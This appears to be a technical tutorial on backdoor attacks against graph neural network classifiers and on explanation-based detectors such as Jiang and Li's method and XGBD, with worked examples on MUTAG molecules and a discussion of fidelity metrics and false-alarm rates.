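# Detecting backdoor triggers in graph neural networks with explanation methods

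## Backdoored graph classifiers and what a detector must find

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). Researchers apply these models to molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and to networks of payments or social-media accounts, to detect fraud. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in a model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the label the attacker wants (the target label) when an input contains a small pattern the attacker chose (the trigger).

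An explainer scores the parts of an input by how much one prediction of a trained model depends on them, usually to help people understand the model. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, were the first to use explainers against backdoors in graph models. They reasoned that if four atoms control the prediction for a whole molecule, an explainer should give those atoms high scores. How far this holds depends on how graph models compute predictions and how attackers plant triggers.

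### Message passing and readout

Each node usually comes with features, a list of numbers that describe it. For an atom, the features may simply record the chemical element. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out a general scheme that covers many graph neural networks. Every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, which starts out as its features. In each round the node adds up messages from its neighbours and uses the sum to update its vector:

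$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions that may differ from round to round. After three rounds, an atom's vector contains information from atoms up to three bonds away. A readout function then combines all the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, for example by averaging them, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for each label.

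If the readout averages the atoms' vectors, four planted atoms in a molecule of eighteen supply 22% of that average directly, and they also alter the vectors of the atoms around them. The attack works only if training has made these contributions strong enough to outweigh the rest of the molecule.

In node classification, the model receives one large graph, such as a social network, and predicts a label for each node from that node's own vector, with no readout. Only nodes within as many steps as there are message-passing rounds can affect the prediction, so attackers attach the trigger to the target node from outside. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a general scheme in which the attacker attaches triggers to some training nodes and gives them the target label, then later attaches a trigger to any node the model should misclassify. In whole-graph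 classification, the inputs are many separate graphs, and the attacker changes the edges inside some of them. The first explanation-based detectors dealt with whole graphs, where the reasoning is easiest to follow.

### How a trigger gets into a model

MUTAG, a small chemical dataset, is a good example because several detection studies use it. It contains 188 nitro compounds, classified by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of graph datasets, reports that the compounds average 17.93 atoms, with a standard deviation of 4.59.

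The simplest attack comes from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. They generated a random subgraph as the trigger, inserted it at randomly chosen nodes in some training graphs, and gave those graphs the target label.

The size of such a trigger is a percentage of the average number of nodes per graph, and its density is the number of its edges divided by the number of its node pairs. The defaults were 20% and 0.8. MUTAG graphs have 17.93 nodes on average, and 20% of that is 3.6, which would round up to 4 nodes. Four nodes form six pairs, and a density of 0.8 gives 4.8 edges on average, so a typical trigger links five of the six pairs, forming two triangles that share a side.

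Suppose 125 of the 188 molecules serve as training data and the attacker can alter twelve of them. The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that carry the trigger, is then about 10%. In each of the twelve, the attacker replaces the bonds among four atoms with the trigger's five bonds and leaves those atoms' bonds to the rest of the molecule unchanged. The attacker also labels all twelve "not mutagenic". The owner, unaware of the changes, trains a classifier on the full training set. Since the twelve molecules have little in common apart from the trigger and the label, the classifier learns to associate the two. When the attacker later puts the trigger into a mutagenic molecule, the classifier labels it "not mutagenic".

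The attack success rate is the share of triggered test graphs that the model assigns to the target label. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Zhang and colleagues reached 78% on graphs of Bitcoin transactions, 82% on Twitter accounts and 75% on scientific collaborations, while accuracy on clean graphs fell by only two or three percentage points. In the same experiments, a clean model gave the target label to 40%, 19% and 25% of the test graphs from other classes without the trigger, and to 51%, 24% and 52% with it. On the Bitcoin and collaboration data, much of the measured success would therefore occur without a backdoor, and a detector that looks for a dominant trigger cannot be expected to find one in every such case.

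In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) trained a generator that designs the edges and node features of a separate trigger for each input graph. The attacker supplies a pre-trained model that already contains the backdoor. In whole-graph classification, the attack's success rate exceeded 91.4%, while accuracy on clean graphs dropped by less than 1.4%.

A trigger can also be a node type or a feature pattern rather than a set of connections. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Sun and Dai, 2025) uses a type of node that occurs naturally in the data, which in a molecule would be a particular kind of atom. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) attacks node classification, using a pattern in certain feature dimensions as the trigger. The attacker changes training labels but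 not the graph.

Sun and Dai's attack is also a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to training samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. An attacker who cannot change labels can therefore still use it. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Twitter's fake-account labels, which are kept in a well-protected internal system. The attack also avoids creating mislabelled samples, which may stand out as outliers.

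### Why nobody can simply look for it

Jiang and Li point out that people can rarely spot a wrong label by looking at a graph, whereas someone looking through poisoned photographs has a fair chance of noticing a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Mutagenicity, for example, is determined by laboratory tests, and a wrong label on a drawing of a compound's atoms looks much like a right one. The nodes of a graph also have no fixed order or place, so a defender can't compare the same position across many graphs, as they could compare the same corner across thousands of images. The trigger can sit on any four atoms, and the defender does not know how many atoms it covers.

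The standard trigger's one conspicuous property is its density. An average MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, which link about 13% of its atom pairs, while the trigger's edges link 83% of its node pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that searches for unusually dense clusters. Even when given the number of nodes in the trigger, the search found it in only 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the collaboration graphs. Deleting the clusters it found left the attack success rate above 70% on all three datasets and cut clean accuracy to between 53% and 59%.

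Their graphs are much denser than molecules, with a third to a half of all node pairs linked, so the search might do better on MUTAG. But the attacker can respond with a sparser trigger, and in their experiments triggers sparser than the surrounding graph still worked. Using a new random trigger for each graph also worked nearly as well as using a fixed one, with 81% success against 82% on Twitter, so there may be no single repeated shape for a defender to find.

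### Why a working trigger should show up in an explanation

Explanation-based detection identifies a trigger by its effect on the prediction, not its appearance. In a mutagenic molecule that contains a trigger, about fourteen untouched atoms still carry the evidence for "mutagenic" that lets the model classify clean molecules correctly. To flip the label, the trigger must raise the probability of the target label by more than all of that evidence can raise the probability of the true one. Jiang and Li conclude that deleting the trigger should make the predicted probability fall sharply, a drop known as fidelity. Deleting the most important part of a clean graph should cause a smaller drop, because several other parts support the same prediction. Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, likewise hold that a backdoored model relies almost entirely on the trigger when one is present.

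The idea came from work on images. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) located the region that most influenced a classifier's decision and pasted it onto clean images to see whether it changed the decision on those too. This caught 96% of attacks on average. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cut out the most influential region and filled in the gap, which reduced the attack success rate from 100% to nearly zero.

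For graphs, some of the most direct evidence comes from attacks that fail. Zhang, Ma and Dai ran four attacks on node classification under clean-label conditions and measured how often trigger nodes appeared among the three nodes that mattered most to a prediction. On the citation network Cora the shares were 12%, 21%, 34% and 42%. On another citation network, Pubmed, the same attacks in the same order had success rates of 22%, 38%, 64% and 71%. Four attacks make a short series, and the two sets of figures come from different data, but they also derived a bound that points the same way. In simplified form,

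$$P(\text{target label}) \le \exp\left(-c\,k\,\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma\right)^2\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of most important neighbours under consideration, $\gamma$ is the share of trigger nodes among them, and $c$ collects terms for how far apart the classes lie and how large the features can be. The proof assumes, among other things, that node features are independent of one another and that $\gamma$ is below one half. When $\gamma$ is small, the attack can hardly succeed. As $\gamma$ approaches one half the bound approaches 1 and rules nothing out. An important trigger is therefore necessary for success in this model, and the theorem leaves open whether it is enough.

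The argument holds only when the trigger conflicts with the rest of the graph, and some poisoned training data contains no such conflict. In a clean-label attack, the training sample's label is correct and its ordinary content already supports that label. Zhang, Ma and Dai found that the clean neighbours dominated the prediction in such samples, rather than the trigger. Label-changing attacks can produce the same situation in some of their training graphs, because an attacker who picks graphs at random will pick some that already had the target label. The conflict returns when the attacker uses the backdoor on an input from another class, because the trigger must then override the input's ordinary content.

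Even when a trigger dominates the model, an explainer may not find all of it. In *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) found that explainers recovered the whole trigger in some graphs but missed most of its edges in others.

### Filtering a training set and screening inputs

Backdoors get into models because owners give up control over part of how the model is built. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) lists three common ways this happens: owners train on data from the internet, pay a third party to do the training, or download a finished model. What the attacker can do and what the defender has to work with both depend on the route. For example, someone who contributes a few training graphs never sees the model, while a malicious training service controls all of it.

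Filtering takes place before a model is deployed. The defender has the training graphs and their labels, suspects that some contain a trigger, and can train any model on them to find out which. Guan and colleagues assume nothing more. Downer and colleagues add a clean validation set, a small collection of graphs known to be free of triggers (50 in the examples they plot). The defender uses the scores of these graphs as a baseline for setting a threshold. Downer and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, which makes the test harder. A clean set helps the defender but isn't always available, since someone who has to download training data from strangers may have no better source for clean graphs.

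Screening happens while the model is in use. The defender has a trained model, which may already contain a backdoor, and sees inputs arrive one at a time without their true labels. Jiang and Li built their detector for screening and also gave it a small clean validation set. The defender can reject a suspicious graph, or delete its suspicious edges and classify what remains. Filtering the training data is useless against the attack of Xi and colleagues, because the backdoor is in the parameters of the downloaded model and the owner's training data are clean.

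### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector scores each graph and flags those with scores beyond a threshold. Studies report detection performance using several measures, and a poor detector can look good on some of them.

- Accuracy is the share of all graphs that the detector sorts correctly.
- Recall is the share of triggered graphs that it flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of clean graphs that it flags.
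- Precision is the share of flagged graphs that really contain a trigger.
- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, equals the chance that a random triggered graph looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

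Precision depends heavily on how common triggered graphs are, whereas recall, the false alarm rate and AUC are unaffected by it. An example is a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate that sorts 10,000 graphs.

| Poisoning rate | Triggered graphs flagged | Clean graphs flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 0.86 | 94.0% | 80% |
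| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 0.77 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 0.63 | 94.8% | 95% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 | 95.0% | 99% |

Every row uses the same detector. As triggers become rarer, its accuracy rises slightly, but its alarms go from mostly correct to mostly false. At a poisoning rate of 5% or less, labeling every graph as clean is more accurate than using the detector.

Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training graphs, so a detector that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 0.90. They compared their method with several others, including two detectors designed for images, whose accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.93. One of the two always flags the 10% of the data with the lowest training loss. On MUTAG, against random triggers, its accuracy was 0.89 and its AUC 0.84. Because it flagged as many graphs as were poisoned, it had equal numbers of misses and false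 alarms, so an accuracy of 0.89 means it caught only about 45% of the poisoned molecules. The other detector labels the whole dataset clean whenever its suspicious cluster exceeds 15% of the data, which results in an accuracy of 0.90 even though it has found no poisoned graphs.

Downer and colleagues criticise earlier work on this ground and report F1 instead. Their own experiments use a poisoning rate of 20%, chosen to give enough poisoned samples for testing. This high rate raises F1, which the table shows falling from 0.86 at 20% to 0.26 at 1% with no change in the detector. Attackers do not need such high rates. Sun and Dai report success rates of about 99% with less than 3% of the training graphs poisoned.

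Low precision may be tolerable in filtering, because each false alarm removes only one training graph and a large dataset can spare a few hundred. In screening, each false alarm makes the system refuse or alter a legitimate input, and triggered inputs may be far rarer than 1%, since an attacker may need the backdoor only once. The size of the clean validation set then limits how low the defender can set the false-alarm rate. If the defender flags only graphs that score higher than all 50 graphs in a clean validation set, about one new clean graph in 51 will still be flagged on average. With 90% recall and triggers in 1% of inputs, fewer than a third of the alarms would be real.

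## How explainers pick out a subgraph, and how well they find triggers

An explainer takes the trained model, the input graph and the predicted label. It returns a mask, which is a set of scores, usually between 0 and 1, for the graph's edges, nodes or features. The highest-scoring elements form the explanatory subgraph. If the graph contains a trigger, the defender hopes that this subgraph is the trigger.

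Testing every possible subgraph takes too long for all but the smallest graphs. A molecule with 20 bonds has about a million possible sets of bonds, and a protein graph with 73 edges has about 10²². Explainers differ mainly in how they avoid this search.

### GNNExplainer

The detectors of Jiang and Li and of Downer and colleagues both use GNNExplainer, the oldest of the explainers described here that were built for graphs. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, defined the best explanation as the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the most mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

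$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the model is fixed, so the task is to find a small subgraph that makes the prediction as certain as possible. Ying and colleagues make this tractable by allowing each edge to be partly present, so they can adjust continuous numbers instead of searching over subgraphs.

A backdoored model might give "not mutagenic" a probability of 0.98 for a mutagenic molecule with 20 bonds, five of which form the trigger. GNNExplainer would explain this prediction as follows.

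1. It assigns each edge a random number and converts it to a mask value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function.
2. It multiplies each edge by its mask value, so that an edge with the value 0.3 carries messages at 30% of their usual strength.
3. It runs the model on the masked graph and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of "not mutagenic". If the probability has fallen to 0.60, the loss is 0.51.
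4. It adds a penalty for the total size of the mask and another for its entropy. An edge at 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and an edge at 0.95 has 0.20, so the entropy penalty pushes values towards 0 or 1.
5. It computes how the total would change with each mask value, moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and returns to step 2. Ying and colleagues repeat this 100 to 300 times.
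6. It removes the edges whose final values fall below a threshold.

The quantity that steps 3 to 5 minimise is

$$-\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e H(m_e)$$

where $A$ is the table of the graph's edges, $X$ holds the node features, $M$ holds the adjustable numbers, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $m_e$ is the resulting mask value of edge $e$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The label $y$ is the one the model predicted, so a defender who screens inputs does not need the true label. Ying and colleagues also learn a mask over feature dimensions, while Downer and colleagues use one over nodes.

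In the example, weakening a trigger edge lowers the probability of "not mutagenic" and raises the loss, so the adjustments keep that edge's value high. Weakening a bond that supports "mutagenic" raises the probability of "not mutagenic" and lowers the loss, so the adjustments push that bond's value towards zero. A clean molecule lacks this contrast because many of its bonds support the same prediction.

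The method is not guaranteed to find the best mask. Part of the derivation assumes that the loss is convex, which would mean that any minimum the descent reaches is the lowest one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false for neural networks, but report that the descent often ends at a good explanation anyway. Two runs on the same graph can also end with different masks because the starting values are random.

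Choices in the last step affect whether the explanation isolates the trigger. On real data, Ying and colleagues chose the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least size ten. An explanation that large must include clean parts if the trigger has only four nodes. For graph classification, they then kept only the largest connected piece, which discards the trigger if that piece is an ordinary part of the molecule.

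Besides the subgraph, GNNExplainer outputs the masks before thresholding and a loss curve, which records the loss at every iteration. Downer and colleagues chose it partly because their composite detector uses these extra outputs. They point out that PGExplainer gives no node mask and that CaptumExplainer, which applies general attribution methods to graph models, does not optimise a mask by gradient descent.

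### PGExplainer, SubgraphX and integrated gradients

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng et al., 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to predict the masks of many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the model's vectors for the two end nodes and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. During training, PGExplainer draws nearly binary masks from these probabilities, runs the model on the masked graphs, and adjusts the small network so that the model's predictions stay close to those it made on the full graphs. A new graph then needs only one pass through the small network, which made PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in the paper's tests.

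Sharing one network may also make backdoors harder to detect. If 10% of the training graphs contain a trigger, the network learns mostly from clean graphs and may learn to pick out the parts that matter in those rather than the trigger.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which scores whole connected subgraphs instead of single edges. SubgraphX finds these subgraphs with Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time until the remaining subgraph is small enough. It repeats this 20 times, favouring removals that have led to high scores but also trying some it has rarely used.

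The score is an estimate of the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's gain fairly among its members:

$$\text{Score}(G_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t \cup G_i) - f(S_t)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability, and each $S_t$ is a random selection of the nodes around the subgraph $G_i$. The score is the average amount that the subgraph adds to the prediction across these selections. A strong trigger should add a lot with almost any selection, and usually more than an ordinary part of a clean molecule would.

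Yuan and colleagues run SubgraphX with 100 random selections per subgraph and consider up to 12 possible removals at each step. Cutting an 18-atom molecule down to four atoms can then take 28,000 runs of the model for a single search path. SubgraphX leaves a node out of a selection by setting the node's features to zero but keeping its edges, because graph models are very sensitive to changes in structure. A trigger made of edges therefore never fully disappears during scoring, since messages can still pass through the blanked nodes in later rounds.

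Integrated gradients works on any neural network whose gradients can be computed. A plain gradient measures how the prediction responds to a tiny change in the input, so it can miss an important feature once the prediction has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input caused the whole rise. A backdoored model's prediction may have levelled off in the same way when the model gives the target label a probability close to 1.

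Their solution is to add up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the edges of a graph, the baseline could be the same nodes with no edges, and the path would raise all the edge weights together from 0 to 1. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction for the input and the prediction for the baseline. If the model gives the target label a probability of 0.98 for the full graph and 0.40 for the unconnected atoms, the edge scores add up to 0.58. The method requires computing 20 to 300 gradients.

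Even methods based on clear principles can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are zero and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while a Shapley method splits it equally. They consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

Guan and colleagues measured how long their detector, XGBD, took per graph with each of three explainers. The last column gives the hours for 2,000 graphs, the size of the AIDS dataset of molecules tested against HIV.

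| Explainer | MUTAG (seconds) | AIDS (seconds) | ENZYMES (seconds) | 2,000 AIDS graphs, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.4 hours |
| GNNExplainer | 6.11 | 5.98 | 6.35 | 3.3 hours |
| SubgraphX | 25.62 | 23.21 | 87.81 | 12.9 hours |

ENZYMES graphs have about twice as many nodes as AIDS graphs. GNNExplainer took about as long on both, while SubgraphX took nearly four times as long on ENZYMES. Yuan and colleagues found the same order of speed on another set of molecules. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds, GNNExplainer 16.2, and PGExplainer 0.02 after 362 seconds of training. Thirteen hours is acceptable for filtering a training set once, and a defender can shorten that by explaining several graphs in parallel. A delay of 23 seconds per input is much harder to justify when screening payments.

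### Fidelity, infidelity and sparsity

Researchers usually don't know which part of a graph a model really relies on, so they test an explanation by changing the graph and running the model again. They first turn the mask into a hard one, $m$, by setting values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. With $f(G)_y$ as the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $y$, the measures for a single graph are

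$$\text{fidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G^{1-m})_y$$

$$\text{infidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G^{m})_y$$

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of elements kept in } m}{\text{number of elements in } G}$$

$G^{1-m}$ is the graph without the explanatory subgraph, and $G^m$ is the explanatory subgraph alone. A good explanation has high fidelity, because removing the subgraph changes the prediction, and low infidelity, because the subgraph is enough to produce the prediction. Many papers use fid+ for fidelity and fid− for infidelity.

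If the explainer finds exactly the five trigger bonds in the example molecule, removing them lowers the probability of "not mutagenic" from 0.98 to 0.15, a fidelity of 0.83. Keeping only those bonds gives 0.95, an infidelity of 0.03. Sparsity is 0.75. In a clean molecule with a predicted probability of 0.90, removing the top five bonds might leave 0.70, a fidelity of 0.20, and keeping only those five might give 0.60, an infidelity of 0.30. The explainability score, fidelity minus infidelity, is 0.80 for the triggered molecule and −0.10 for the clean one. Jiang and Li designed their detector to use this expected gap.

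*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes another way to combine the measures, which is to take the harmonic mean of fidelity and one minus infidelity. For these two molecules, the results are 0.89 and 0.31.

Infidelity can be negative, and a trigger makes this more likely because removing the evidence for "mutagenic" can raise the probability of the target label. Downer and colleagues measure the distance between the model's output and the given label and take the absolute value of the change in that distance, so a rise counts as much as a fall of the same size.

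These figures depend strongly on how much of the graph the explanation covers. An explanation that consists of the whole graph has an infidelity of zero and usually a high fidelity, but it doesn't single out any part of the graph. *FlowX* (2022), which presents another explainer, notes that sparser explanations tend to have lower fidelity and higher infidelity, so it compares methods only at similar sparsity. Explanation size matters for detectors too, because a threshold set with five-edge explanations has little meaning for ten-edge ones.

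The measures usually distinguish explainers from random importance scores. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), most explainers did better than random at sparsity levels of 0.6 and 0.7, although a few did worse on some datasets.

### When a falling probability reflects an unfamiliar graph

The main objection to these tests is that a graph with a piece cut out may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's predicted probability may then fall because the graph is unfamiliar, not because the missing piece was important. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images with altered pixels. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) raises it for graphs, using the MUTAG dataset of molecules. In MUTAG, the group of atoms that makes a molecule mutagenic, NO₂, has only two edges. A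 model trained on whole molecules has never classified two edges alone, so its output for them may mean little.

They tested the measures on data in which a known pattern, or motif, determines the label. They started from the correct explanation, removed some of its edges and added others, and checked whether the measures ranked the resulting explanations correctly. As more edges change, fidelity should fall and infidelity should rise, so their correlations with the number of changed edges should be −1 and +1 respectively. The results below are for graph classification with two common types of graph network, GCN and GIN. BA-2motifs is a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on which of two shapes is attached to a random graph.

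| Model and data | Fidelity (ideal −1) | Infidelity (ideal +1) | Robust fidelity (ideal −1) | Robust infidelity (ideal +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −0.28 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | 0.89 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | 0.82 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | 0.91 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

On MUTAG, the ordinary measures were nearly useless for the GCN but nearly perfect for the GIN. The objection therefore matters more for some models than for others, and a detector that works on one architecture may not work on another.

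The robust versions make smaller changes to the graph. Robust fidelity removes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10%, and robust infidelity keeps the whole explanation and removes each other edge with a probability of 10%. Zheng and colleagues average the results over 50 random samples. With these versions, the rankings in the table become perfect. But for a GIN that classified nodes in a synthetic graph of trees and grids, robust fidelity had a correlation of +1, the reverse of what it should be.

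Robust fidelity may also miss a small trigger because it removes so few edges. If each of five trigger edges has a 10% chance of being removed, the whole trigger remains in 59% of the samples. Even when one edge is removed, the model may still respond to the rest. Raising the removal rate would strengthen the signal but would again produce graphs unlike those the model was trained on.

A detector can tolerate some of this distortion because it only has to separate triggered graphs from clean ones. If the defender sets the threshold using clean validation graphs cut in the same way, the threshold already reflects the effect of cutting. Detection suffers when the distortion varies so much among clean graphs that their scores overlap with those of triggered graphs.

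Removing a trigger also produces a less unusual graph than isolating it does. A molecule without its trigger still has most of its original structure, so it resembles a damaged clean molecule, whereas the trigger alone resembles nothing in the training set. Fidelity should therefore be more reliable than infidelity when the trigger has been located correctly.

Distortion can also favour one label. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found that a GIN trained on MUTAG represented the explanatory subgraphs of a mutagenic molecule as closer to the non-mutagenic molecules. If the model tends to classify small fragments as non-mutagenic, clean non-mutagenic molecules will have low infidelity, just as triggered ones do when the target label is "not mutagenic". A detector's false alarm rate could then depend on which target label the attacker chose.

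*GInX-Eval* deals with unfamiliar graphs by fine-tuning the model on graphs with pieces removed. This is less suitable for a defender checking a downloaded model for a backdoor, because fine-tuning changes the model under examination.

### Comparing explanations with known triggers

In a backdoor experiment, researchers plant the trigger themselves, so they can compare it directly with the explanation. Synthetic datasets for testing explainers allow a similar comparison. In BA-2motifs, the shape attached to a random graph determines the label, much as a trigger would. In the examples Luo and colleagues show, PGExplainer found the whole shape, while GNNExplainer missed some important edges. But the random graph contains no evidence for either label, whereas a triggered molecule still contains evidence for its true label.

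Results on real molecules were more mixed. In one molecule from a larger set of 4,337, also called MUTAG, Luo and colleagues show that GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and only part of an NO₂ group. Carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they explain little about the label. PGExplainer found both NO₂ groups in the same molecule.

Downer and colleagues looked at explanations of triggered graphs from three datasets. In a MUTAG molecule, GNNExplainer's node mask kept only trigger nodes and its edge mask kept all six trigger edges. In a graph from PROTEINS, a set of protein structures, the explanation included both trigger and clean parts. In a graph from DBLP, the explanation kept every trigger node, along with some clean ones, but missed most of the trigger edges. PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer were similarly inconsistent. These individual examples give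 no success rate, but they show that a defender cannot assume the explanatory subgraph is the trigger.

Guan and colleagues report better results. In their MUTAG examples, with triggers of three and four nodes, SubgraphX found subgraphs that matched the poisoned nodes very well. However, they made a match easier by limiting explanations on MUTAG to four nodes, the size of their standard trigger there. A defender who does not know the trigger's size cannot choose the limit so well. In the examples of Downer and colleagues, GNNExplainer did best on MUTAG, so the good match may be due as much to the dataset as to the explainer.

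GNNExplainer's objective may explain why a mask can miss trigger edges even when the model depends on the trigger. The objective rewards a subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction, so if three of the six trigger edges are enough to produce the target label, the mask can omit the other three without penalty. The explanation then correctly identifies edges that are sufficient for the prediction but leaves out part of the trigger the attacker planted.

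The strength of the penalties may add to the inconsistency. Downer and colleagues set the entropy weight to 1 and the size weight to 0.0001 to get decisive subgraphs that preserve the trigger. With these weights, if an edge hardly affects the prediction, the size penalty does little to remove it from the explanation, but the entropy penalty strongly pushes its mask value toward 0 or 1. The random starting value can then decide whether the edge stays. Some irrelevant clean edges would stay in the explanation, and some redundant trigger edges would drop out. A stronger size penalty would remove more of the clean edges, but also more of the redundant trigger edges. If the defender then deletes only the edges in the explanation, the trigger edges left in the graph may still be enough to activate the backdoor.

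## Detection by one score: removing or isolating the explained subgraph

An explanation that contains only part of the trigger can still reveal a backdoor if removing or isolating the explained subgraph affects the model's predictions differently for triggered and clean graphs. Two detectors measure this effect with one score per graph. Jiang and Li's detector compares the model's prediction for the whole graph with its predictions for the explanatory subgraph alone and for the rest of the graph. Guan and colleagues' detector, XGBD, keeps the explanatory subgraph and its immediate surroundings, and flags the graph if the model still predicts the label with near certainty.

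### Scoring and repairing each input

Before screening inputs with Jiang and Li's detector, the defender computes the explainability score (fidelity minus infidelity) of every graph in the clean validation set and uses the highest score as the threshold.

1. Run the model on the graph to get a label and its probability.
2. Run an explainer to score the edges, and put the highest-scoring ones in the explanatory subgraph.
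3. Run the model on the graph without those edges and on those edges alone, and compute the explainability score.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, delete the explained edges and use the model's label for what remains. Otherwise, keep the original label.

Suppose the highest score in the validation set is 0.40. The model assigns "not mutagenic" a probability of 0.98 for a mutagenic molecule with a trigger. The probability is 0.10 without the explanatory subgraph and 0.95 with the subgraph alone. Fidelity is 0.88, infidelity is 0.03 and the score is 0.85, so the detector flags the molecule. For a clean molecule, the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. Fidelity is 0.20, infidelity is 0.35 and the score is −0.15, so the detector does not flag it.

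The repair in step 4 does not require running the model again, because the model already classified the molecule without those edges in step 3. The probability of "not mutagenic" fell to 0.10, so the new label is "mutagenic", which is correct.

Using the highest clean score as the threshold keeps false alarms rare, but one unusual graph can then make the detector much less sensitive. If the prediction for one validation molecule depended on a single group of atoms and the molecule scored 0.88, the detector would miss the triggered molecule above. Adding validation graphs can only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged, so a larger set tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

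Jiang and Li expect the remaining false alarms to do little harm, arguing that the model will usually give a clean graph the same label after it loses a few edges, much as people can recognise a cat with its ears covered. That may be true of most clean graphs, but probably not of those the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector flags a clean molecule only if its fidelity exceeds its infidelity by at least 0.40. Unless infidelity is negative, deleting the explained edges then lowers the probability by at least 0.40. A prediction of 0.85 would fall to 0.45 or less, which is below one half and changes the label.

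### Choosing how many edges to delete

An explainer ranks the edges but does not show where the trigger ends, so the defender has to choose how many to delete. Deleting too few may leave enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, and deleting too many removes evidence for the graph's true label. The right number depends on the size of the trigger, which the defender does not know.

Jiang and Li estimate it from how unevenly the mask distributes importance. In a graph with 100 edges, a trigger of ten edges concentrates its influence on those ten, so their scores stand out. A trigger of 80 edges spreads its influence so widely that few edges stand out. The coefficient of variation measures this unevenness:

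$$c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the edge scores and $\mu$ is their mean. Jiang and Li restrict $c_v$ to values between 0 and 1 and use it as the sparsity, the share of edges left out of the explanatory subgraph. A more uneven mask therefore leads to fewer deletions. The table applies the rule to three invented masks for a graph with 20 edges.

| Mask | Mean | Standard deviation | $c_v$ | Edges in the explanatory subgraph |
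|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trigger edges at 0.9, 15 clean edges at 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 8 |
| 15 trigger edges at 0.9, 5 clean edges at 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 13 |
| No trigger, 10 edges at 0.5 and 10 at 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 18 |

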